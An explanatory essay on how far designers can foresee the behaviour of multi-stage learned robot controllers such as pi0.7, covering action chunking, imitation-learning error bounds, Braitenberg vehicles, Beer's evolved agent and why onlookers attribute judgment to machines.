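# Foreseeing the behaviour of multi-stage learned robot controllers, and why observers see judgment in them

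## Learned robot controllers and what it takes to foresee them

A robot controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, mostly for repetitive work in places like assembly lines. A growing number of robots now run on large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movement. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the change to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model with image input that it had trained to generate robot actions directly.

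A robot's policy is the function that maps what it senses to what it does next. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model (a network already trained on large amounts of images and text). Google DeepMind released its newest VLA in November 2026, and Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Many robots that use VLAs have two or more learned parts between sensor and motor, each using the output of the one before. Together these parts form a multi-stage learned controller, and its designers often cannot say in advance what the robot will do.

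People who watch these robots often talk as if the machine had made up its mind. One question is what kinds of evidence let a designer foresee the robot's behaviour. Another is why onlookers see intention or judgment in it, and whether doing so helps them predict it. The two questions are linked by the claim that the same opacity that keeps designers from foreseeing the behaviour also prompts onlookers to see a mind.

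### From the camera to the motors

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to "put the soup in the basket". *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA of the same name, made by Physical Intelligence, in enough detail to trace that instruction through every stage of the controller.

| Stage | Takes in | Passes on | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | camera images, the task, earlier subtasks | a subtask in words | in the background; the later stages use its latest output |
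| Image generator (optional) | current images, the subtask | up to three pictures of the wanted result | at each new subtask, or after 4 seconds |
| Backbone, 4 billion parameters | images, wanted result, text, joint positions | activations | every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds |
| Action expert, 860 million parameters | activations, random noise | 50 future actions | five passes per prediction |
| Motor controller | the next action | motor commands | 50 new targets a second |

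Up to four cameras each supply as many as six recent frames, spaced a second apart. The high-level policy turns the instruction into a more immediate goal such as "pick up the soup can", or a person can supply this text instead. The image generator then produces pictures of how the scene should look when the step is done, with the gripper closed around the can. Ai and colleagues added the pictures because text is not specific enough. For example, "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. They call the generator a world model, though the term more often means a network that predicts future observations from current ones and the robot's actions.

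All of this goes into the backbone, the pretrained vision-language part of the VLA. The text also contains a few settings. The training data included slow and failed attempts, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, so at run time the engineers use the settings to request the top quality score and no mistakes.

The backbone passes on activations, the numbers that a network layer produces while it processes one input. For example, a layer with three units might produce 0.2, 1.7 and 0 for a picture with the soup can in it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the same picture without the can. The second number then carries information about the can. Real layers have far more units, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of the numbers.

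The action expert is a separate, smaller network that turns those activations into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), controllers use chunks because one slow pass through the backbone then covers many control steps, and because the movement is smoother.

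Most current action experts produce the chunk by a method called flow matching. *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets it out compactly. In training, the engineers take a chunk A from a recorded demonstration, draw random noise ε of the same shape, and mix the two:

A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, τ and the backbone's activations, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time there is no demonstration, so the computation starts from fresh noise, moves part of the way in the predicted direction, and repeats. π0.7 takes five such steps and ScaleVLA four. Starting from noise lets flow matching reproduce either route if some operators carried the can to the left of a bottle and others to the right. A network trained to output one best answer might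 average the two routes and run the can into the bottle.

A simple controller then drives each joint towards its target, pushing harder the further away the joint is and damping the motion. This controller has no camera input. π0.7 predicts actions in chunks of 50 and executes 15 or 25 of them before a new prediction takes over. At 50 actions a second, that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of movement computed from pictures taken before it began. If someone slides the basket aside during that time, the arm keeps moving towards the old place until the next chunk arrives.

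The next chunk starts from a world that the robot has already changed. If the gripper brushes the can and the can rolls a little, the next picture shows the can in a new place, and the robot's next movement is based on that picture. A process in which each action changes what the robot senses next is called a closed loop. A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a task, real or simulated. Feedback can help or hurt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force, while a reaching arm can hide the object from the camera. Small errors can also compound.

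How often the controller replans from new observations is partly a choice. In *Rho* (2026), another VLA with a backbone and an action expert, the training recipe sets the prediction length and control rate, and whoever deploys the robot decides how much of each chunk to execute before replanning. Two robots with identical networks can therefore react differently when the same basket is moved, so testing one doesn't fully test the other.

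### Three ways to divide the work

Engineers can divide the path from camera to motor into stages at different places. In the classical pipeline, they write the interfaces between stages by hand. One module locates a soup can, a planner computes a grasp and a path, and a controller follows the path. Some of these modules may be learned. For example, Gao and colleagues describe pipelines in which one network draws a box around whatever a phrase refers to and another refines the box into an exact outline. But engineers still define in advance what a box or an outline means, and anyone can check either one against the image.

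When the planner and executor are trained separately, the planner usually passes words to the executor instead. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes the overall task and the current observation and outputs an intermediate command. The executor follows that command for five steps before the planner issues another. Google DeepMind's robots use a similar split. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for London, where the planner checks the itinerary and a weather forecast, then sends the executor an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The successor to Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides the work the same way, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*.

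Commands in words are easy to read but lose a lot of detail. Chen and colleagues argue that a planner may work out exactly where to grip an object and still have no way to convey this to the executor. They propose training the executor on finer commands, down to "move left" and pixel coordinates. A person can still read these, so a richer interface can remain readable. They also expect an executor that receives only such commands to learn fewer accidental associations between the task, the reasoning and the action than most single-network designs do. This expectation is based on how the training works and would need its own test.

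In a VLA trained as one network, the action expert takes in the backbone's activations directly. The phrase "trained as one network" is somewhat loose, because in π0.7 the action expert's training signal never reaches the backbone, which learns from a separate objective, and ScaleVLA updates only the action part. This design is distinctive because the backbone passes activations to the action expert instead of words or coordinates, through a channel that may turn out to be narrow.

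Some VLAs also write text before they act. Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write "move the gripper to the left" and then make the movement, and its makers say that people can use this text to predict the robot's next steps. People can do so only to the extent that the text is faithful, which they cannot establish from the text alone. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects the computation that produced the action.

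The designs differ in how easily an engineer can find out why a robot missed a grasp. Gao and colleagues list three possible causes: an out-of-date position estimate, an unsuitable grasp, or late execution. With a classical pipeline, an engineer can compare the logged position of the can with the camera image. With a hierarchy, the log shows whether the planner's instruction named the soup or the tomato sauce next to it. If it named the soup, the engineer has to look for the fault in the executor. A single network produces no human-readable intermediate record unless its makers add one. π0.7 is a mixed case, with readable subtasks and pictures at the higher level and activations at the lower level.

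Some engineers cannot inspect even the activations. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which customers upload data, adapt the company's latest models and run them on its servers through a hosted gateway. The company says it can update the underlying models rapidly. A customer who has to vouch for a robot controlled this way may have little evidence beyond the robot's behaviour.

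### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these networks learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. An operator steers the arm by remote control and puts soup in the basket a few hundred times. Training then adjusts the network until its output for the recorded pictures matches what the operator did. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) credits large-scale imitation learning with the most compelling results in robot manipulation so far, but distinguishes what a robot can do in a demonstration from how reliably it works in everyday use.

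One reason for the gap is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters. For example, the basket may have stood on the left in every demonstration but stand on the right in the customer's kitchen. The shift can also be in the instruction alone. Physical Intelligence's data contained many episodes of food going from the fridge to the microwave and none collected for the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the company's earlier models struggled. Ai and colleagues explain that a model trained on scenes where the robot always does the same thing will often repeat that behaviour whatever the instruction. π0.7 did much better, but it needed the generated pictures to succeed at this task.

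### Four things a designer may want to foresee

A designer may want to foresee a controller's average success rate, the kind of failure, the exact movement in a given scene, or the behaviour in untested scenes. Evidence that helps foresee one of these can be useless for another.

The average success rate is the share of rollouts that end with the soup in the basket. It applies only to a particular task on particular hardware. In Google's own tests of Gemini Robotics 2, according to Innovation Post, a humanoid robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in. Simulation can replace some real trials. The Gemini Robotics Team ran over 90% of its test episodes for version 1.5 in a simulator, after finding that simulated and real tests ranked models in much the same order. A designer can use a correct ranking to choose which version to keep but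 not to predict how often that version will drop the can, and the team still requires real trials to determine quality.

Two robots that each fail one time in five can have very different consequences if one leaves a can standing and the other sweeps it off the table. Agia divides failures into erratic ones, which show up as inconsistency between successive predictions, and failures of task progress, in which the robot keeps acting but the task does not advance. An engineer who knows what kind of failure to expect, but not when, can still limit the arm's force or set a timer that calls for help.

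Predicting the exact movement is much more demanding. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) states that the starting noise fully determines the chunk when the input, the network and the numerical settings are fixed. A designer who also fixes the noise can therefore compute the next second of commands exactly, but if the noise varies, the designer can predict only a range of chunks by sampling many of them. In both cases, the designer can compute only one chunk ahead, because the following chunk depends on pictures that have not been taken yet.

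In a laundry experiment by Ai and colleagues, someone could have correctly predicted that the policy π0.7 would succeed about as often as expert operators and still have been wrong about nearly every motion. They had π0.7 fold shirts on a large pair of industrial arms for which they had collected no folding data, and compared it with ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt on that machine either. The policy succeeded 80% of the time and the operators 80.6%. On the smaller robot that supplied most of the folding data, people often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits their geometry better.

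In a home, the scenes that matter most are those nobody tested, and they are also the hardest to get evidence about. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They add that the dataset is so large that they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen. Their main demonstration was loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the training data included a different make of robot arm opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside. The company regards those episodes as quite different and says that generalization consists of recombining known pieces. That is a fair defence of the model's usefulness, but it helps a designer less. Success that depends on a similar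 example in the training data is weak evidence about a scene without one, and the designer may not know which case applies.

The robot's success also depends on the instructions it gets. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded with the air fryer 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time with a person guiding it. A list of untested scenes would therefore also have to include untested ways of instructing the robot.

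### What an onlooker sees

Ai and colleagues write that the policy "discovers" strategies on the large arms. Someone watching the shirt-folding might go further and say that the robot considered its own reach and picked the better grip. That person would be crediting the robot with judgment, which here means believing that a machine weighed the situation and chose, rather than just responding. Judgment in this sense is something observers attribute to a machine, and there may or may not be anything inside the machine that corresponds to it.

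Something as trivial as a pause can make a robot seem to be exercising judgment. According to Innovation Post, older robots stop while they compute the next decision, and Google's newer planner removes the pause by computing during the current movement. If an older robot's arm halts above two cans, it may look to a person in the kitchen as if it is hesitating over which one is the soup, but the delay comes from the processor and would occur even if there were no cans.

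Seeing a mind in a robot might still be a good way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance", and argued that the success of its predictions justifies it. Someone who takes this stance towards the soup robot will expect the can to end up in the basket, but will have no particular expectation about the angle of the gripper.

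## Small machines whose workings are fully known

Anyone can check a description of a machine made of two sensors, two wires and two motors against everything that happens inside it. If the description goes beyond what those parts do, the observer has added the rest. Nobody can yet make the same check when someone says that π0.7 worked out a better grip for its large arms. Researchers have built or imagined such simple machines since the 1940s, partly to see how little mechanism it takes before people start talking about fear or love.

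### Tortoises and vehicles

The neurobiologist William Grey Walter built two robots, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949 out of war surplus parts and old alarm clocks. People called them tortoises because of their shells and the way they moved. Each had a light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and circuitry that did the work of two nerve cells. A tortoise steered towards light and turned away from whatever it bumped into. Those two responses were enough to take it around obstacles and make it look as if it was exploring the room.

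In one experiment, a robot tortoise built by Grey Walter, with a lamp on its nose, approached a mirror. The lamp flickered and the tortoise shook. Walter argued that the same behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". But a simple feedback loop can produce this kind of flicker. If the circuit switches the lamp off whenever the light sensor receives enough light, the lamp's reflection in the mirror will switch it off. The reflection then disappears, the lamp comes back on, and the cycle repeats. A white wall that reflected enough light would have the same effect, so the flicker is weak evidence of self-awareness.

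Walter's remark is only weak evidence that people see more mind in a creature whose circuits they don't know. An animal also resembles a human in many other ways that a tortoise made of clock parts does not.

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary machines. Vehicle 1 has one temperature sensor wired to one wheel, and it moves faster where it is warmer. Friction keeps pushing it off a straight course. The course notes *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* quote his comment that an onlooker would call it alive, because no "particle of dead matter" moves quite that way.

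Vehicles 2 and 3 have two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back. Each sensor connects to one wheel, either on its own side or on the opposite side. An excitatory wire speeds the wheel up as the light gets brighter, and an inhibitory wire slows it down. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 4. In this example, an excitatory wire sets the wheel's speed equal to the reading, and an inhibitory wire sets it to 10 minus the reading. The vehicle turns toward the side with the slower wheel.

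| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | same side, excitatory | 8 | 4 | turns away from the lamp, then slows down in the dark | fear |
| 2b | crossed, excitatory | 4 | 8 | turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer | aggression |
| 3a | same side, inhibitory | 2 | 6 | turns towards the lamp and slows to a stop near it | love |
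| 3b | crossed, inhibitory | 6 | 2 | moves slowly near the lamp, turns away and speeds up | exploration |

Each word depends only on which way the vehicle turns and whether it speeds up. Vehicles 2b and 3a both head for the lamp, but 2b speeds up as it approaches, which looks like an attack, while 3a slows down, which looks like affection.

Describing the vehicles in terms of feelings can also lead to wrong predictions. If a lamp stands directly ahead of Vehicle 2a, both sensors give the same reading, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the vehicle drives into the lamp, speeding up as it goes. Someone who knows the wiring can predict the collision, but someone who thinks the vehicle is afraid of the lamp will expect it to keep away. The choice of word depends on the setting too. The AI researcher Rolf Pfeifer invented a robot based on Vehicle 2, and the roboticist Koh Hosoda described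 its behaviour as tidying up.

Braitenberg used psychological words on purpose, and he was only one observer. To learn what people in general see, psychologists have to test people who don't know the mechanism, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel did with their film of moving shapes.

Knowing a mechanism completely also doesn't prove that it has no mind. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain wouldn't show that the person felt no fear. Vehicle 2a's two wires are a reason to doubt that it feels fear, because they can't support most of what the word implies, such as a memory of being hurt or a response to other dangers. Braitenberg keeps adding parts until, according to Shalizi's review of the book, descriptions in mental terms become irresistible. Vehicle 4, for example, has thresholds, so it may do nothing until the light reaches a certain level and then suddenly move, as if it had been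 pondering.

### Why building is easier than inferring

Braitenberg summed up one lesson of the vehicles as the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". The web page *Braitenberg Vehicles*, written by a programmer who built a vehicle simulator, explains that guessing a machine's internal structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. One reason is that many different mechanisms can produce the same movements. A robot that approaches a lamp and stops could be Vehicle 3a or could have a camera, a map and a planner.

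In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing describes a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. When someone typed in a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to "predict any replies to untried values". He knew every instruction in the program, but an outsider could watch it for years and still be unable to predict the next number.

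It would be odd to see a mind in that program, however unpredictable it was. Turing had given a possible reason two years earlier in his report *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If they can explain and predict its behaviour, "or if there seems to be little underlying plan", they are little tempted to imagine intelligence. On Turing's account, then, the behaviour must both be unpredictable to the observer and appear to have a plan behind it. A stream of apparently random numbers meets only the first condition. His account therefore counts against the simplest version of the opacity claim, that opacity alone prompts people to see a mind. Turing offered the remark as an observation and didn't test it.

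In the 1950 article, Turing also expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. An outsider watching the Manchester program knows just as little about its workings but can't predict anything it will do. A designer may partly understand a mechanism without being able to predict much of its behaviour, or the reverse.

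### The checkers program that beat its author

Ten years later, this question arose in practice with a program that learned to play checkers. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how such machines work. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time, works out from past games which weights would best have separated wins from losses, and then plays on with those weights.

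According to Wiener, a human opponent can't help forming an opinion of the machine's "chess personality". A machine with fixed weights seems rigid, while one that learns seems much less so, because tricks that used to beat it may stop working. The only difference in the mechanism is that the learning machine updates its weights.

After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it only after it had acted, too late to prevent the damage. He warned that automation takes away the designer's "effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions, leaving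 the designer without the information needed to decide when to step in.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He holds that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel kept to this view and decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

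Samuel was largely addressing whether the machine had intentions of its own, and Wiener whether its designer could foresee what it would do. Samuel was right that every move followed from his rules and the games the program had learned from. But someone who writes rules can't always work out their consequences in time. The program is good evidence for Wiener on this point, because if Samuel had been able to work out its best moves during a game, he could have played them himself and wouldn't have lost to it. He could still predict that it would probably win.

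### Fourteen neurons

Samuel at least chose the factors that his program weighed. Nobody chose the connections in the agent that Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed in 2003. The agent exists only in simulation. It has a round body that moves left and right along a line while an object falls from above, and its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors point upwards in a narrow fan. They feed five interneurons, which are all connected to one another and drive two motor neurons. That makes 14 neurons and 70 connections. Each neuron's state s changes according to the equation

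τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and Iᵢ is the input from a sensor, if the neuron has one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, while g sets how steeply a neuron responds and θ sets the level at which it responds. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron's state changes, so the network's current state depends partly on what its sensors registered a moment ago.

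A computer search found the weights and other settings by varying them at random and keeping the versions that did best on 24 test drops. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on those drops and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones. It moves under the object, sweeps back and forth beneath it, and then either settles under a circle or moves well away from a diamond. An onlooker might say that the agent inspects the object and then decides what to do.

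Beer tested this by swapping the shape in mid-fall. If the agent had decided at a particular moment, only swaps before that moment would have changed the outcome. Instead, the agent's commitment came and went several times during the fall and became stable only when the final movement was nearly complete. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to say the agent decided before it acted. In this case, the onlooker describes a moment of decision that the mechanism doesn't have.

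In further tests from the outside, Beer added and removed the corners that distinguish a diamond from a circle. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner facing it made very little difference. This suggested that the agent responds to width. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond about 42, and the agent generally switches from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. But it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, which are nearly diamonds. The search had used only circles and diamonds, so a designer who tested just those two shapes would not have found this error.

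To explain the error, Beer had to look inside the network. He calculated the sideways speed at which the network would eventually settle if the object were frozen at each position above the agent. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves to centre the object, regions where it moves away, and a zone along the midline where it stops. Because the neurons respond with a lag, a moving object overshoots the midline and swings back across it several times, which produces the sweeping movement. A circle enters the stopping zone at the fourth crossing and stays there. With a wider object the zone starts higher up, so it can trap the object at an earlier crossing, as it does with the near-diamonds at the third.

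If this is right, even wider diamonds should get caught at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tried them and found errors at the second crossing for widths of about 48 to 54, and at the first from about 59 upwards. He had correctly predicted failures on objects unlike any used in the search, which is what a designer of a household robot would most like to be able to do.

The analysis took a lot of work for such a small network. Beer's article runs to 35 pages, and the philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, calls it a "tour de force". UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* (2024) reports that Jeff Yoshimi and Scott Hotton's book about the simpler Braitenberg vehicles took ten years. Beer found an interneuron that is off most of the time and seems to do almost nothing. When he removed it, the agent's score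 on diamonds barely changed, but its score on circles fell from about 95% to 89%, because the neuron matters at one point in the behaviour.

Beer could draw his map because the agent's world contains a single object whose position takes two numbers to describe. Nobody can draw such a map for every set of camera images that π0.7 might receive, and its backbone and action expert together have 4.86 billion parameters, so his neuron-by-neuron analysis cannot be repeated on it. There may still be a shorter description of what a large network does, as there was with width, but success on 14 neurons is no reason to assume that one exists or that it would hold in untested scenes.

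The small machines also provide only limited evidence about onlookers. They show that describing a machine as afraid or as deciding can go well beyond its mechanism. Anyone can list exactly what the word "fear" adds to a description of Vehicle 2a's wiring. Nobody has an equivalent account of π0.7 to compare with the claim that it picked the better grip, so the vehicles don't show how much of that claim comes from the person watching.

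## What can be proved about errors and safety

Beer mapped everything his network of 14 neurons would do. A designer who can't do that for another network may still be able to prove something weaker, such as a limit on how far the robot will stray from its demonstrations, or a set of positions it can never reach. Each proof rests on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. The mathematics is rarely in doubt, so the question for a designer is whether a real robot meets those assumptions.

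### How small errors grow

Suppose a robot arm has to follow a recorded path, and every command from its policy is off by 1 mm in the same direction. Some of the error from earlier steps also carries over. If e(t) is the arm's distance from the path after t steps, then

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 1 mm, with e(0) = 0.

The number a is the factor by which the robot and its policy together multiply an existing error at each step. At a = 0.95 the error shrinks by 5% per step, at a = 1 it stays the same, and at a = 1.05 it grows by 5%.

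| Steps | a = 0.95 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 mm | 10 mm | 13 mm |
| 50 | 18 mm | 50 mm | 209 mm |
| 100 | 20 mm | 100 mm | 2.6 m |

At π0.7's rate of 50 actions a second, 100 steps take two seconds. The three arms would be hard to tell apart for the first fifth of a second. After two seconds, one is 2 cm off and will hardly drift any further, while another would be 2.6 m off if nothing stopped it. The policy's error per command is 1 mm in every case, so a designer who measures only how closely the commands match the demonstrations can't tell how far the arm will stray. That also depends on a.

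Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on this kind of growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). The limit applies to policies that choose from a list of separate actions, such as a planner choosing between "open the drawer" and "pick up the soup can". Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encountered, and let T be the number of steps. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the policy's expected total penalty is at most T²ε higher than the demonstrator's.

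A short calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows where the square comes from. Suppose a robot performing a task of T steps never recovers from a mistake, so every step from its first mistake onward fails. A first mistake at step t then causes T − t + 1 failed steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). With one mistake per thousand choices, the robot fails an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of failed steps. If a mistake had no effect on what the robot saw next, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

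Nobody can improve this limit without further assumptions or better data, because on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. To reduce the extra cost, they run the trained policy, record the situations it reaches, ask the demonstrator for the right action in each, add the answers to the dataset and train again. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a person could stand a toppled can up again in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the robot has dropped a glass jar, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is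 no better than before.

These limits help with only one of the four things a designer may want to foresee, the average success rate, and only for tasks that start the way the demonstrations did. They can also be very loose. For 1,000 steps and one mistake per thousand choices, T²ε is 1,000, which even a policy that failed at every step would satisfy. The limits also treat the controller as a single function, so a designer can't use them to trace errors that one separately trained stage passes to the next.

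### Continuous movements are harder to imitate

A planner can pick exactly the same command as the demonstrator, but a policy that outputs joint angles almost never can. If the demonstrator moved a joint to 30° and the policy moves it to 30.001°, Ross and Bagnell's ε counts that as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learning algorithm with enough examples can get arbitrarily close to a smooth function and still never match it exactly. Then ε is 1 and the limit is T², which is more than the largest possible total loss over T steps. They note that for discrete actions, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a training objective with which a longer task may do no extra harm. That result also depends on exact matching, so it doesn't carry over to joint angles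 either.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured errors as distances and chose conditions that look as favourable as possible. The dynamics, or how the robot and its surroundings respond to a command, have no randomness or sudden jumps, and neither does the demonstrator's behaviour. Disturbances fade exponentially both when nobody steers the robot and when the demonstrator does, so a in the recurrence is below 1 in both cases. The learning algorithm is given only recorded demonstrations, without a description of the dynamics or any trials on the robot. It has to output what they call a "simple" policy, in which commands depend only on the current state and vary smoothly with it, and any random noise is the same in every state.

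Even so, they prove that the error grows exponentially on some tasks. If an algorithm can get the error on the demonstrations down to ε, the error in a rollout of H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H·ε, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy's commands may change. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations and outputs a simple policy, even one that also knows how the task is scored.

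The proof uses two robots that look the same in the recordings but need opposite treatment. The state has two parts, x and y, and the command has two parts, u and v. Setting the construction's one free parameter to 0.2 gives the following pair.

| | Next state | Demonstrator's command |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | x becomes 1.2x + 0.3y + u; y becomes −0.3x + 0.6y + v | u = −1.2x − 0.3y; v = 0.3x |
| Robot 2 | x becomes −0.95x + 0.3y + u; y becomes 0.6y + v | u = 0.95x − 0.3y; v = 0 |

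Both robots settle to zero if nobody sends a command. Both demonstrators bring x to zero in a single step, while y shrinks to 60% of its value. Suppose x is zero throughout the recordings of these demonstrations. On either robot, the demonstrator then sends u = −0.3y and v = 0, and y shrinks in the same way. The recordings are identical, so no algorithm can tell from them which robot was recorded.

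A policy that copies the demonstrator has to include the term −0.3y. It also has to choose a command when x is not zero, a case no recording shows. If its response to x is linear, its command is u = kx − 0.3y for some constant k. On robot 1, x then becomes (1.2 + k)x at each step, so it shrinks only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2. On robot 2, x becomes (−0.95 + k)x, so it shrinks only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so no k works for both robots. Even with the best compromise, k = −0.125, x grows in magnitude by 7.5% a step on either robot.

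Copying makes robot 1 unstable. When the robot receives no commands, a rise in x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back. The copied term −0.3y cancels this pull. A policy that sent no commands would be stable, but it wouldn't do the task. The full proof adds another region of states where the right command is too complicated to learn exactly, which ensures that x starts out slightly wrong.

This is a worst-case result. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such tasks exist, but nobody has shown that putting soup in a basket is one of them. An algorithm given the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that are stable on the actual robot. Engineers usually know a good deal about how their robot's arm responds, but much less about how a can responds when the arm pushes it.

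The theorem has exceptions. For example, a robot's state might be a single number x that becomes either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u after a command u, where the sign is fixed but unknown. No simple policy can keep x small in both cases, but one that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x can. If its first command is wrong, an error of 1 mm grows to 3 mm, and the next command removes it. A policy with a memory could instead work out the sign by comparing its last command with the result. A policy that isn't smooth could switch the sign of its command according to the size of the error. A policy could also toss a coin at each step to choose the sign of its command. After five steps, an error of 1 mm would then have a 31 in 32 chance of being gone and a 1 in 32 chance of having grown to 243 mm.

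π0.7 is not a simple policy in this sense. It commits to many actions at once, and because its action expert starts from random noise, its output can vary a lot in one situation and very little in another. The theorem about simple policies therefore doesn't apply to it, though that is a long way from a proof that its errors stay small.

More sophisticated policies don't help if the robot is unstable without constant correction, like a two-legged robot that would otherwise fall over. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on some tasks with unstable robots, the error grows at least as fast as 2^H, again up to a ceiling, for every algorithm that learns from demonstrations alone. The result requires the state to have enough dimensions, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

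Better data helps even on unstable robots. If the demonstrator's recordings scatter widely enough around the usual path, and the demonstrator recovers from disturbances, ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth in error. In the example of the two robots, a few recordings with x away from zero would have been enough to tell which robot it was.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the difficult system behind their proof. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in rollouts rose, so choosing the version with the lowest held-out error would have meant choosing one of the worst. Sending random commands beat every trained policy, because the system settles by itself. They built this system to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often real arms have the same problem, but it does show that falling error on held-out demonstrations is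 not enough to establish that a robot is getting better.

### Why action chunks help

In the same simulations, policies that executed several actions before taking a new observation avoided the exponential growth in error. Nearly all large robot policies now work this way, and researchers disagree about why it helps.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that if the robot is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, the error in a rollout is at most a constant times the error on the demonstration data, no matter how long the task is. The constant depends on how stable the robot is and how sharply the policy reacts. The policy doesn't react while a chunk runs, so a disturbance has time to fade. If the disturbance shrinks by 5% a step, 28% of it is left after 25 steps, and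 a bad reaction then has less to amplify.

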